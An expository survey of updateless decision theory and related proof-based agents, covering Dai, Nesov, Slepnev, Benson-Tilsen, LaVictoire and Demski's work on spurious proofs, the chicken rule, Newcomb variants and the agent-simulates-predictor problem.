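Wei Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish TDT, so he combined ideas from the same forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The result, which forum members came to call updateless decision theory, does not use the diagrams that TDT depends on.

### Source code, input and output

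Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. Any program that calls S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, which Dai calls a computational consequence. The choice of Y also has logical consequences, because it determines what other programs do if they call a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of that output.

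Dai treats the physical world as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. An agent that does not know which program the world is can work with a list of candidates P1, P2, … and a utility function over the ways they might run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the rule in full. On input X, each possible output Y has the value

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over the sequences E,

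and the agent returns the output with the highest value. Each sequence E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ contains one complete execution history for each program. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run in exactly that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. The agent uses M to trace what depends on its output, as a TDT agent uses the arrows in its causal diagram. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, describes TDT as closer to CDT because the agent intervenes on a node in a causal diagram, and UDT as closer to EDT because the agent considers what to expect given a certain output.

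The other difference is that Dai's rule does not require the agent to discard the programs that its input has ruled out. His example is the Counterfactual Mugging problem, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin has landed heads.

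A TDT agent that has taken in this observation will refuse. Its output does influence Omega's forecast, but the forecast affects the payoff only if the coin lands tails, and the agent knows that it didn't. A UDT agent still counts both ways the coin could have landed. With a perfect predictor,

EU(pay) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100.

So it pays, and it would pay with any predictor that is right more than 50.5% of the time. Before the toss, the TDT agent would also have wanted to be an agent that pays. TDT is therefore reflectively inconsistent on this problem by the test that Yudkowsky applied to CDT.

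An agent that does not update can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn one by one from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each colour that came up. The best rule over all possible orders of the balls is to give red a probability equal to the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. The agent gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as it would if it updated by Bayes's theorem. Its behaviour differs from ordinary updating only when its output on one input affects what happens in situations where it receives another.

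### From single outputs to whole policies

An agent following Dai's 2009 rule chooses an output for the input it has received. Dai assumed that such agents would end up following the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs, since each would consider its logical links to the others. In 2010 he found an apparent counterexample and changed the rule.

In an example from LessWrong's article, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and believes it would have chosen $10 on tails with probability q. If it treats that other choice as independent of the present one, asking for $10 is worth 10q and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it asks for $10 when q is above 2/3. If it would hold the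 same belief about heads after seeing tails, it would ask for $10 then too, and the matching choices would confirm its beliefs.

The revised theory, UDT1.1, selects a whole policy, a function f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the sequences E.

The agent finds the best policy f without looking at its input X, then returns f(X). In the coin example, it compares the four policies and asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands. *UDT1.01* (2024) compares the older agent to one player in a game where all players want the same thing. Such games can have equilibria in which no player gains by changing only their own move, although all would be better off if they changed together.

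Choosing a policy takes a lot of computation. With two possible observations and two acts at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent may have to act, and 2 to the power of 1,023 policies. *UDT1.01* points out that the agent also needs to know in advance how the environment responds to each policy. UDT1.1 defines what the agent should do but gives no practical method for working it out.

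Selecting policies is also a separate idea from treating one's choice as the output of a computation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) separate the two with a pair of blackmail cases in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In one, a researcher who can predict an AI system perfectly from its source code has built a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The system can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, because that is cheaper, so the researcher releases it. A version of CDT that selects policies in advance would choose never to pay, so the researcher would not release the virus.

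In the second case, the researcher forecasts from a copy of the system's *original* code. The system may modify itself after he obtains the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. Policy selection doesn't help a CDT agent, because its actions have no causal effect on what the copy does. It would pay, and might even spend money to avoid a modification that made it refuse. An agent that treats its decision as the output of a computation it shares with the copy will modify itself to refuse, and the researcher can work this out from the original code. UDT combines policy selection with this idea of shared computations, which is the only one of the two that TDT has.

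Policy selection can also lead an agent to carry out threats that leave it worse off. If Alice says she will hunt down anyone who steals from her, and Bob steals a trifle, she should let it go under CDT. According to LessWrong's article, UDT instead recommends going after him, provided people were unlikely enough to steal from someone with that policy, because the policy was worth having even though Alice is now in the rare situation where she loses by following it.

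### Controlling a program that takes no input

If the world is a program and the agent is part of it, it isn't obvious what there is for the agent to influence. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, takes up this question with several versions of Newcomb's problem. Here is one of them, where action 1 means taking only box B and action 2 means taking both boxes:

```
world2():
    if agent2() = 1 then B := 1,000,000 else B := 0
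    if agent() = 1 then return B
    return B + 1,000
```

The predictor is `agent2()`, a program that always gives the same output as `agent()` but may have very different code. `world2()` and the two programs it calls take no input, so `world2()` has no variable for the agent to set. Nesov calls such programs constant, because their code alone determines what they return.

One could add such a variable by hand, replacing the call to `agent()` with a parameter called "action". Nesov warns against this because anyone who varies the parameter while leaving `agent2()` unchanged will reason as CDT does and take both boxes. The parameter marks only one of the two places where the decision matters, which makes the other easy to miss. Nesov therefore has the agent start from the program without the parameter and work out for itself what depends on its decision.

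The agent can do this because it may not know an output that is already fixed. It can prove some facts about `world2()`, though perhaps not what it returns. Statements about the agent's own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1", are unusual because the agent generally can't infer whether they are true, but makes them true or false by deciding. Suppose it proves that if it returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000, and that if it returns 2, the world returns 1,000. Nesov calls this pair of statements a moral argument for returning 1. By acting on this argument, the agent determines what `agent()` returns, and therefore what `agent2()` and `world2()` return. Nesov calls this "ambient control", since the agent's influence does not have to start from any particular place in the world.

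### An agent that searches for proofs

Dai left the mathematical intuition unspecified. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) replaced it with a search for proofs. Here A is the number that `agent()` returns and U is the number that `world()` returns. Slepnev's first agent goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, notes every theorem of the form "A = a → U = u", and takes the action a from the theorem with the largest u. The agent returns only one number, so most of these theorems have false premises, but it makes the premise of the chosen theorem true by acting on it.

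This version has an arbitrary constant, the maximum length, that the problem doesn't determine. If the agent instead searches without a limit and stops at the first theorem it finds for each action, that theorem may be misleading. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented an agent that avoids both difficulties, based on an idea he shared with Nesov. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a PA proof of a statement stops exactly when such a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves the statement.

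```
agent():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A ≠ a" then return a
    for each action a:
        find a number u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, which Slepnev describes as playing chicken with the universe. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent immediately takes it. Quining lets the agent's code refer to A and U.

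Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box when the world is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, as in the program `world()` above.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". Both follow from the text of `world()`, and neither proof uses the agent's code. If `agent()` returns 1, the first line fills box B and the program returns its contents. If `agent()` returns 2, box B is empty and the program returns the $1,000.

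**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other value of U for either action. Suppose it also proved "A = 1 → U = 42". Since U cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, PA would then prove A ≠ 1. The chicken rule would make the agent return an action that PA had proved it would not return, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. The same argument works for any other wrong value and for action 2.

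Because PA is sound, the chicken rule also never takes effect. The second loop therefore finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and the agent takes one box and gets the million. The same reasoning makes it cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box. If it could, it would also prove A ≠ 2, and the chicken rule would make the agent return 2. The proof just given assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove. So each action remains consistent with PA, although the agent and the world are deterministic. If PA proves a consequence for every action, Slepnev's agent returns the action that PA proves to be best.

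### A world that reads the agent's text

Let T be the complete text of Slepnev's agent, and consider a predictor that is hostile to that text:

```
world_text():
    if the text of agent is T then B := 0 else B := 1,000,000
    if agent() = 1 then return B
    return B + 1,000
```

The agent's text is a finite string, and PA can check that it matches T. PA therefore proves that box B is empty, and so proves "A = 1 → U = 0" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". Lemma 2 still holds, since any other provable value would again lead to a proof that the agent will not take some action. The agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000. A program that only returns 2 also takes both boxes, but it receives $1,001,000 because its text differs from T.

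If we reverse the first line so that the predictor favours T, the provable values are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. The agent again takes both boxes, and it gets $1,000,000 more than before because of the reversal, not because it decided any better.

Like a TDT agent, Slepnev's agent takes one box when the predictor's forecast depends on its output, and both boxes when the forecast depends on something that its output cannot affect. It needs no diagram to tell the two cases apart, because the difference shows up in what PA proves about the world program. Its text is out of its control by the time it runs. (If a predictor classifies the agent by what it can prove about its behaviour, the agent may have something to gain by acting as a simpler program would.)

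### Five dollars or ten

The proof that the agent takes one box uses the chicken rule only in Lemma 2. The rule is there because without it the agent can fail an easier problem, choosing between $5 and $10 when the world program returns whatever it takes. For each action, the agent without the rule looks for a provable value and uses the first one it finds. It then takes the action with the higher proven value, which can be the $5.

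The problem comes from the arrow in "A = 10 → U = 0". In PA, a statement of this form is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes $5, then "if it takes $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes $10, it gets a billion" are both true. A spurious proof is a valid proof of such a statement when the statement is true only because the agent will not take the action.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) shows how the agent could find one. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

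1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent finds the proof.
2. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true because the agent took $5 and got $5, and the second half is true because it did not take $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. PA has proved nothing false.

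The first step assumes that PA can prove enough about the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, points out that a proof may exist without being the one the agent finds first. If the argument worked for every agent, we could swap the two amounts and prove that the agent also takes the $10, a contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen makes that order explicit. For each action, the agent has a list of possible values. It asks an oracle about them in turn and stops at the first value that PA proves would follow from the action. Suppose the list for the $10 action begins with 0 and the list for the $5 action begins with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take $10, it would also prove "A = 10 → U = 0", along with every other conditional about that action. The oracle would confirm the first value on the $10 list, so the agent would record 0 for the $10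 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So PA proves "if it is provable that A ≠ 10, then A ≠ 10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5.

His general theorem gives the action such an agent will take. For each action, the agent records either the true value or the first value on its list, and these numbers determine its choice. With two actions and no ties, it picks the worse one if the first value listed for the better action is lower than both the first value listed for the worse action and the worse action's true value. If the list for the $10 action had begun with 20, the agent would have taken the $10.

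### A malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, made the point precise with an agent that checks whether a proof supplied by a separate program, Q, is valid, instead of searching for proofs itself.

```
world():
    if agent(Q()) = 1 then return 5
    return 10

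agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a is best here then return a
    otherwise decide by other means
```

The world returns 5 if the agent chooses action 1 and 10 if it chooses anything else. Let X be the statement "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 5, and if it returns anything else, the world returns at most 5". The agent treats a proof of X as a proof that action 1 is best. The malicious Q searches through all proofs until it finds one of X, then passes it on.

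If X is provable, then Q finds the proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and the world returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its premise is false. PA can prove all this about the three programs, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent acts on a valid proof and gives up $5.

Slepnev concludes that UDT cannot use just any mathematical intuition that produces valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead the agent to a bad action. This can happen without a malicious designer. Suppose that the world program runs a long and pointless calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 returns 10 has to follow that calculation, so it becomes long, but the spurious proof can skip it and stays about the same length. If the designers had the agent look first at actions with short proofs, which seems a harmless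 way to save time, the agent might find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

The chicken rule deals with both examples when the agent has an oracle. In the $5 and $10 example, a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0" would combine with the natural proof of "A = 10 → U = 10" to give A ≠ 10, and the agent would immediately take the $10. In Slepnev's example, suppose the agent applies the rule before it looks at Q's proof. The world's code shows that any action other than 1 pays 10, whereas X limits the payoff to 5, so PA can derive from X that the agent returns 1 and does not return 2. If X were provable, the rule would therefore make the agent return 2. The step from "X is provable" to X no longer holds, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

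### Why an agent without the rule fails somewhere

Benson-Tilsen's theorem leaves little room to replace the chicken rule with something that looks less like a trick. Suppose the agent knows which actions and outcomes are possible but not which action leads to which outcome. He proves that the agent is guaranteed the best result if and only if every list begins with a value at least as high as any possible outcome. This ordering in effect reproduces the chicken rule. If PA proved that such an agent would not take some action, the agent would record this top value for it and then take an action with the top value recorded, which would contradict the soundness of PA.

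Much the same reasoning works without lists. Suppose an agent responds to a proof of A ≠ a by doing something other than a, and PA can verify this from the agent's code. Then PA proves "if A ≠ a is provable, then A ≠ a". By Löb's theorem PA proves A ≠ a, so the agent never takes a. This holds whatever the utility of a, even in a world where a yields more than every other action. A careful version of the proof has to allow for agents that check their actions one after another, but the conclusion is the same. An agent that does best in every simple world must be ready to take each action if PA proves that it won't.

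These results concern worlds where PA proves some consequence for every action. Worlds with several agents that have oracles often don't meet this condition, because PA may be unable to prove what the other agents will do.

The order of an agent's proof search can have the effect of the chicken rule without a separate line of code. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one that provably leads there. Modal UDT has this form. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would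 also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then return that action, or another that provably leads to the best outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein also show that the protection covers only an agent reasoning about itself. It fails when the same procedure evaluates a program that always returns Low, because nothing makes that program do what PA has proved it won't do. Suppose High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that it would get 3 if it returned Med. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

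### What the chicken rule leaves open

Benson-Tilsen himself is not fully satisfied with the rule. An agent that uses it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and nobody had shown that a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

Slepnev's agent also evaluates actions it will not take in an odd way. A model of PA is any structure in which PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain additional, infinitely large numbers. Anything PA cannot refute is true in at least one model, so in Newcomb's problem there are models in which the agent takes both boxes. The final step of its program picks one box, so it can take both only if the chicken rule applies. In these models, one of the infinitely large numbers counts within the model as a proof that the agent does not take both boxes. The agent's conclusions about what would happen if it took both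 boxes depend entirely on such models.

This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoff depends only on what the agent returns. But suppose the agent chooses between two actions. The first pays the bottom prize if PA proves that the agent will not take it, and the top prize otherwise. The second pays something in between. In the models where Slepnev's agent takes the first action, such a "proof" exists and the action pays the bottom prize, so the agent takes the second. In reality there is no such proof, and the first action would have paid the top prize.

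Halting oracles don't exist, so any agent that could be built needs a version of the rule that works with a limited search. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives one. Suppose we know that the natural proofs of each action's utility are no longer than L. If a spurious proof about action a were also no longer than L, combining it with the natural proof about a would give a proof of A ≠ a only slightly longer than 2L. So the agent first checks every proof up to that length, and if it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action. Since PA is sound, the agent will find no such proof. Every spurious proof must therefore be longer than L, so the agent finds the natural proofs first.

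The drawback is that somebody has to know L. A commenter on Nesov's post added that the length of this first search is part of the agent's code, so lengthening the search may also lengthen proofs about the agent, and L may grow as we try to make the search longer than L. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs don't use the agent's code. Nesov accepted that it could happen in other problems.

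### Later attempts at repair

The trouble arises when the agent can prove what it will not do, but making it uncertain about its action does not reliably solve the problem. A common suggestion is to have the agent pick an action at random with some small probability. Soares and Fallenstein, however, describe an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. When it considers the cases in which it takes that action, it finds that it is damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset, so the best action looks bad. Uncertainty about the world does not solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still have the same problem within that 95%.

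A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post illustrated a further difficulty that arises with probabilities. Let action 1 pay 1,000 and action 2 pay 5. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true. An intuition can therefore give high probability only to true statements and still lead the agent to the wrong action every time. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues more generally that an agent should not infer that a choice is good from the fact that it would have made it. The probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to something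 infinitesimal.

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) returns to proofs and proposes an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a known L. For each action s, the agent searches PA proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that s leads to some payoff, it records the payoff and moves on to the next action. If it first finds a proof that it will not do s, it does s immediately. Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff for s has length n. Then PA has no proof shorter than n that the agent will not do s, because the agent would have found it and done s. So the agent never records a payoff for s by first proving that it won't do s and then deriving an arbitrary payoff. The author came up with this rule independently and added a note when Nesov pointed out that it was the chicken rule.

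The proposal gives a weaker guarantee than Nesov's version. A spurious proof that reaches its conclusion by another route could still be shorter than the natural one, and the agent would record the wrong payoff and stop searching. Slepnev designed his world with the long calculation to produce this situation. The 2023 post suggests continuing the search for, say, another 100 steps before moving on. That helps only if the extra search is long enough to find the contradiction between the spurious proof and the natural one, which again requires knowing how long the natural proof is.

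The post also has a joke version of the rule for human readers. They should first draw up a list of acceptable options, then consider their options one at a time. If they ever conclude that they definitely would not do something, they must do it without further thought. The rule is harmless in Slepnev's agent only because PA never proves anything false. An agent with less reliable reasoning would sometimes wrongly conclude that it would not take an action, and then take it.

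Other recent work changes the logic in which an agent reasons, though its aims are more general than repairing UDT. Więckowski (2025), in *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, develops rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions, with steps that depend on whether an assumption is factual. These rules are relevant to the arrow in "A = 10 → U = 0", which is true merely because its first part is false. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) addresses Löb's theorem, the other ingredient of a spurious proof. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and it offers two replacements in which the argument behind the theorem fails. An agent that reasoned about its own proofs in this way could not use Löb's theorem to conclude that it should take the $5.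 It would also lose the argument by which FairBot cooperates with its copy, which uses the same theorem.

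## An agent that can compute what its predictor will do, 2011 to 2019

The proof-based agents described so far win Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs their code, but they can lose when the predictor lacks the computing power to do so. In 2011 Slepnev posted such a problem, "agent simulates predictor", and credited it to Gary Drescher. The boxes are the usual ones, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and how much computing power the agent has, and it predicts the choice by reasoning from those facts. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and see its prediction.

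Here is a version in which both sides look for proofs:

```
world():
    if predictor() = "one box" then B := 1,000,000 else B := 0
    if agent() = "one box" then return B
    return B + 1,000

predictor():
    look through all proofs up to length N about what agent() returns
    if one of them settles the question then return the choice it proves
    return "both"
```

The agent also searches for proofs, with a limit much higher than N. A step-by-step record of the predictor's run amounts to a proof of what the predictor returns, and the agent's limit is high enough to include that proof.

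1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what it returns.
2. Suppose the result is "one box". Then box B is full, and the agent can prove that one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,001,000. It takes both.
3. Suppose the result is "both". Then box B is empty, and the agent can prove that one box pays nothing and both pay $1,000. It takes both.
4. The predictor cannot carry out the agent's long search, but it can follow steps 2 and 3, which are short. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty.
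5. The agent runs the predictor, finds that box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

One reader thought the set-up contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees the choice while the agent treats the forecast as the same whatever it chooses. Slepnev replied that the predictor predicts correctly. The agent's simulation is also correct. In the ordinary problem, the agent could prove only how the contents of box B depended on its choice. Here it also has a proof of what is in the box that doesn't mention the choice. In terms of probability, the forecast is certain, so it stays certain whichever act the agent conditions on. A UDT agent therefore compares the rows of the payoff table within one column, as a CDT agent does.

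### What the predictor rewards

An agent that took one box without running the simulation would do much better, because the predictor could see that it would take one box. But if an agent runs the simulation and then takes one box for a reason too complicated for the predictor to follow, the predictor finds no proof that it will do so and leaves box B empty.

| Agent | Choice | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
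| Decides by a short argument | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates, then compares payoffs | both | empty | $1,000 |
| Simulates, then decides in a way the predictor can't follow | one box | empty | $0 |

The first and third agents make the same choice, but their payoffs differ by a million dollars. By Yudkowsky's definitions, the problem is therefore not algorithm-invariant, and so not decision-determined. The predictor rewards a procedure that it can follow to the answer "one box".

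The simulation does no harm if the predictor can prove that the agent will ignore the result. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any long proof would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could win by producing the long proof and disregarding it, but that the decision theories of the time had no rule for disregarding a valid proof.

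The problem is also milder than the Alphabetical Box, where an agent has to stop maximising utility to win. Here an agent could in principle win while still maximising utility, if it found a short argument for taking one box and acted on it.

### Two answers on fairness

In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, one member asked whether the problem is fair. The member was inclined to accept that Newcomb's problem is fair because only the decision matters, but doubted that the same reasoning applied to a predictor that can forecast only agents below a certain level of complexity.

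Slepnev shared the doubt. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, which turned out to be more or less equivalent: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. The "agent simulates predictor" problem does not translate into any of them, and he thought it unfair in spirit. But he had found no good definition of fairness for ordinary programs without oracles, so he left the question open.

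The opposite answer came from imagining a long series of such problems. In each round, the agent and the predictor have enough computing power to know the results of all earlier rounds, and the predictor learns from those results to make its forecast. If the agent keeps following some policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, however the agent's code is written. Then only the policy matters, which makes the problem fair.

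These answers are about somewhat different problems. A predictor that learns from a track record doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning, while Slepnev's predictor can use only that reasoning. The series makes the payoff depend on behaviour by letting the predictor observe more of it.

Another participant cared less about definitions and called a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, in this case bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars; otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't understand UDT in any detail but has heard that it is very good at prediction, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. The agent does worse because it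 knows more, even though nobody in the game is prejudiced against UDT.

### Computing power against stronger axioms

Step 4 of the argument above is hard to justify because, to be sure what the agent will do, the predictor has to rule out that the agent's search finds a proof of something false. If both reason in PA, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle, since PA cannot prove its own consistency.

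In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the FairBot paper, wrote up a model that avoids this by giving one side more computing power and the other side the stronger axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets. The model depends on a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that such a program finishes within a given time, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns 1, then PA proves that it does, because PA can always verify a finished run.

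In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms. It searches ZFC proofs up to some large length for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then the next best, and so on. The predictor searches all PA proofs without limit. By the lemma, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it whatever it does, so it proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, because it would act on such a proof, the predictor would foresee that, and ZFC would be inconsistent. The agent therefore takes one box. PA can verify the agent's finished run, so the predictor fills the box.

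The second case swaps the two searches. The agent now has unlimited PA proofs, and the predictor has ZFC proofs of limited length.

- If the predictor returns "one box", PA proves that it does, so the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000 and takes both.
- If the predictor returns "both", the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both.

ZFC can prove all this quickly. The predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty. This is the agent-simulates-predictor problem again, with a proof that the predictor can predict the agent's choice.

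The agent wins if it has reason to trust the predictor and cannot compute the forecast separately, and loses if it can compute the forecast but has no general reason to think it accurate. A commenter on LaVictoire's post pointed out that the losing agent's theory cannot prove the predictor's theory consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing" but never proves "if I take one box, I get a million". If the agent could prove both statements or neither, it would at least not have a one-sided case against the better policy.

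LaVictoire also wrote up a cleaner version, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, that has no limits on proof length. It replaces PA with PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property F", where a program can check F for each n. This theory is like PA with access to a halting oracle. ZFC also proves that this theory is sound, and the two cases have the same outcomes as before.

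### Adding axioms at each search

Strong axioms do not guarantee that a predictor can forecast an agent called escalating modal UDT, although these models suggest that strong enough axioms should.

Ordinary modal UDT, the proof-based agent written in provability logic, uses the same theory in every search. In a later search it can't assume that the theory it used earlier is consistent, so it sometimes fails to prove things it otherwise could. The escalating version uses a stronger theory in each successive search, moving up the sequence PA+1, PA+2, and so on, where PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent and PA+2 is PA with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

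Let N be larger than the number of searches. LaVictoire conjectured that PA+N would always predict this agent correctly, and that the agent would do well in simple environments whose payoffs depend only on its action and on what PA+N proves about that action. Both parts are false. In the two counterexamples, action 2 always pays 5 and the payoff of action 1 depends on the predictor:

| | PA+N proves the agent takes action 2 | PA+N does not prove it |
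|---|---|---|
| Action 1, first environment | 10 | 0 |
| Action 1, second environment | 0 | 10 |

In the first environment, the agent can't prove that action 1 pays 10, so it takes action 2. If it did prove this, it would take action 1, which would pay 10 only if PA+N had falsely proved that the agent takes action 2. PA+N does not prove that the agent takes action 2, even though it does. Since PA+N cannot prove its own consistency, it has a model in which it is inconsistent and "proves" everything, including that the agent takes action 2. In that model, action 1 pays 10, and the agent finds a "proof" of this and takes action 1. A theory can prove only statements that hold in all its models, so the predictor cannot forecast the agent's actual choice.

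In the second environment, the same strange model makes action 1 yield nothing. If the agent found a proof that action 1 yields 10, it would take action 1 in every model, including this one, where the proof's conclusion is false. So it finds no such proof and gets only 5. This time PA+N does predict the agent, and given the prediction, action 1 really would have yielded nothing. A program that always returns action 1 gets 10. A predictor can forecast modal UDT reliably if it has all true statements of a sufficiently rich logical form as axioms, but no program can list those axioms.

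### Deciding before the simulation is finished

Nesov suggested early on that the agent should decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to work out the decision. The agent would try to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor forecasts one box, and would act on that proof before it could learn the actual forecast.

Slepnev made some progress with this idea on an easier problem, the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle wins, because the oracle answers instantly. An agent without one has trouble if N is a large number with no short description. Any proof about the world program has to mention N, so it is longer than the logarithm of N, and a search through all proofs of that length takes more than N steps.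 By the time the agent finds the proof, the predictor has already stopped running it and assumed that it will take both boxes. If N is huge but easy to describe, an agent that keeps track of its own running time can find the proof early enough. Slepnev concluded that a program can treat its running time, like its output, as something it chooses.

Making a proof-based agent stop its search early in exactly the right cases is harder. The agent would have to notice both that the predictor could still follow it if it acted now and that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. The first condition requires a short search and the second a long one, and the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it unlikely that any search length satisfies both.

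*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) avoids this problem by using probabilities instead of proofs. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market and improves them as it runs. If the agent has time for n stages, it first stops after a much smaller number f(n), such as the logarithm of n. It uses its rough beliefs at that point to choose a policy, which is a program that determines how to act on whatever the full n stages will reveal. Then it runs the remaining stages and follows the policy.

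Suppose the predictor can run the market for fewer than n stages but well over f(n). It can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy, but not everything the agent will learn later. When the agent chooses the policy, it doesn't yet know the forecast but can see that the forecast will depend on the policy, so it chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent will choose a policy that takes one box with a probability just above 95%, and collect the extra $1,000 in the remaining cases.

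The same method handles a problem in which a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never have existed. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant any. It therefore has to choose its policy before it knows this, which may be impossible if it knows from the start through its axioms or senses.

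Demski calls the method a dirty trick and acknowledges its drawbacks. The theory doesn't specify how to choose f. If f grows slowly, the agent decides early enough to handle more problems of this type, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies because its early beliefs are poor. The agent also commits to its policy, so it can't keep considering whether another would be better.

No choice of f helps with a problem called Troll Bridge either. The agent occasionally acts at random to learn what its options do, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses on one of these random rounds. Crossing normally yields 10, staying away yields 5, and crossing on a random round yields 0. If it is provable that crossing yields 0, then the agent crosses only on random rounds, so crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields 0, and the agent stops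 choosing to cross. Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that the proof works for this kind of agent, and Demski agreed that somebody should check it more carefully.

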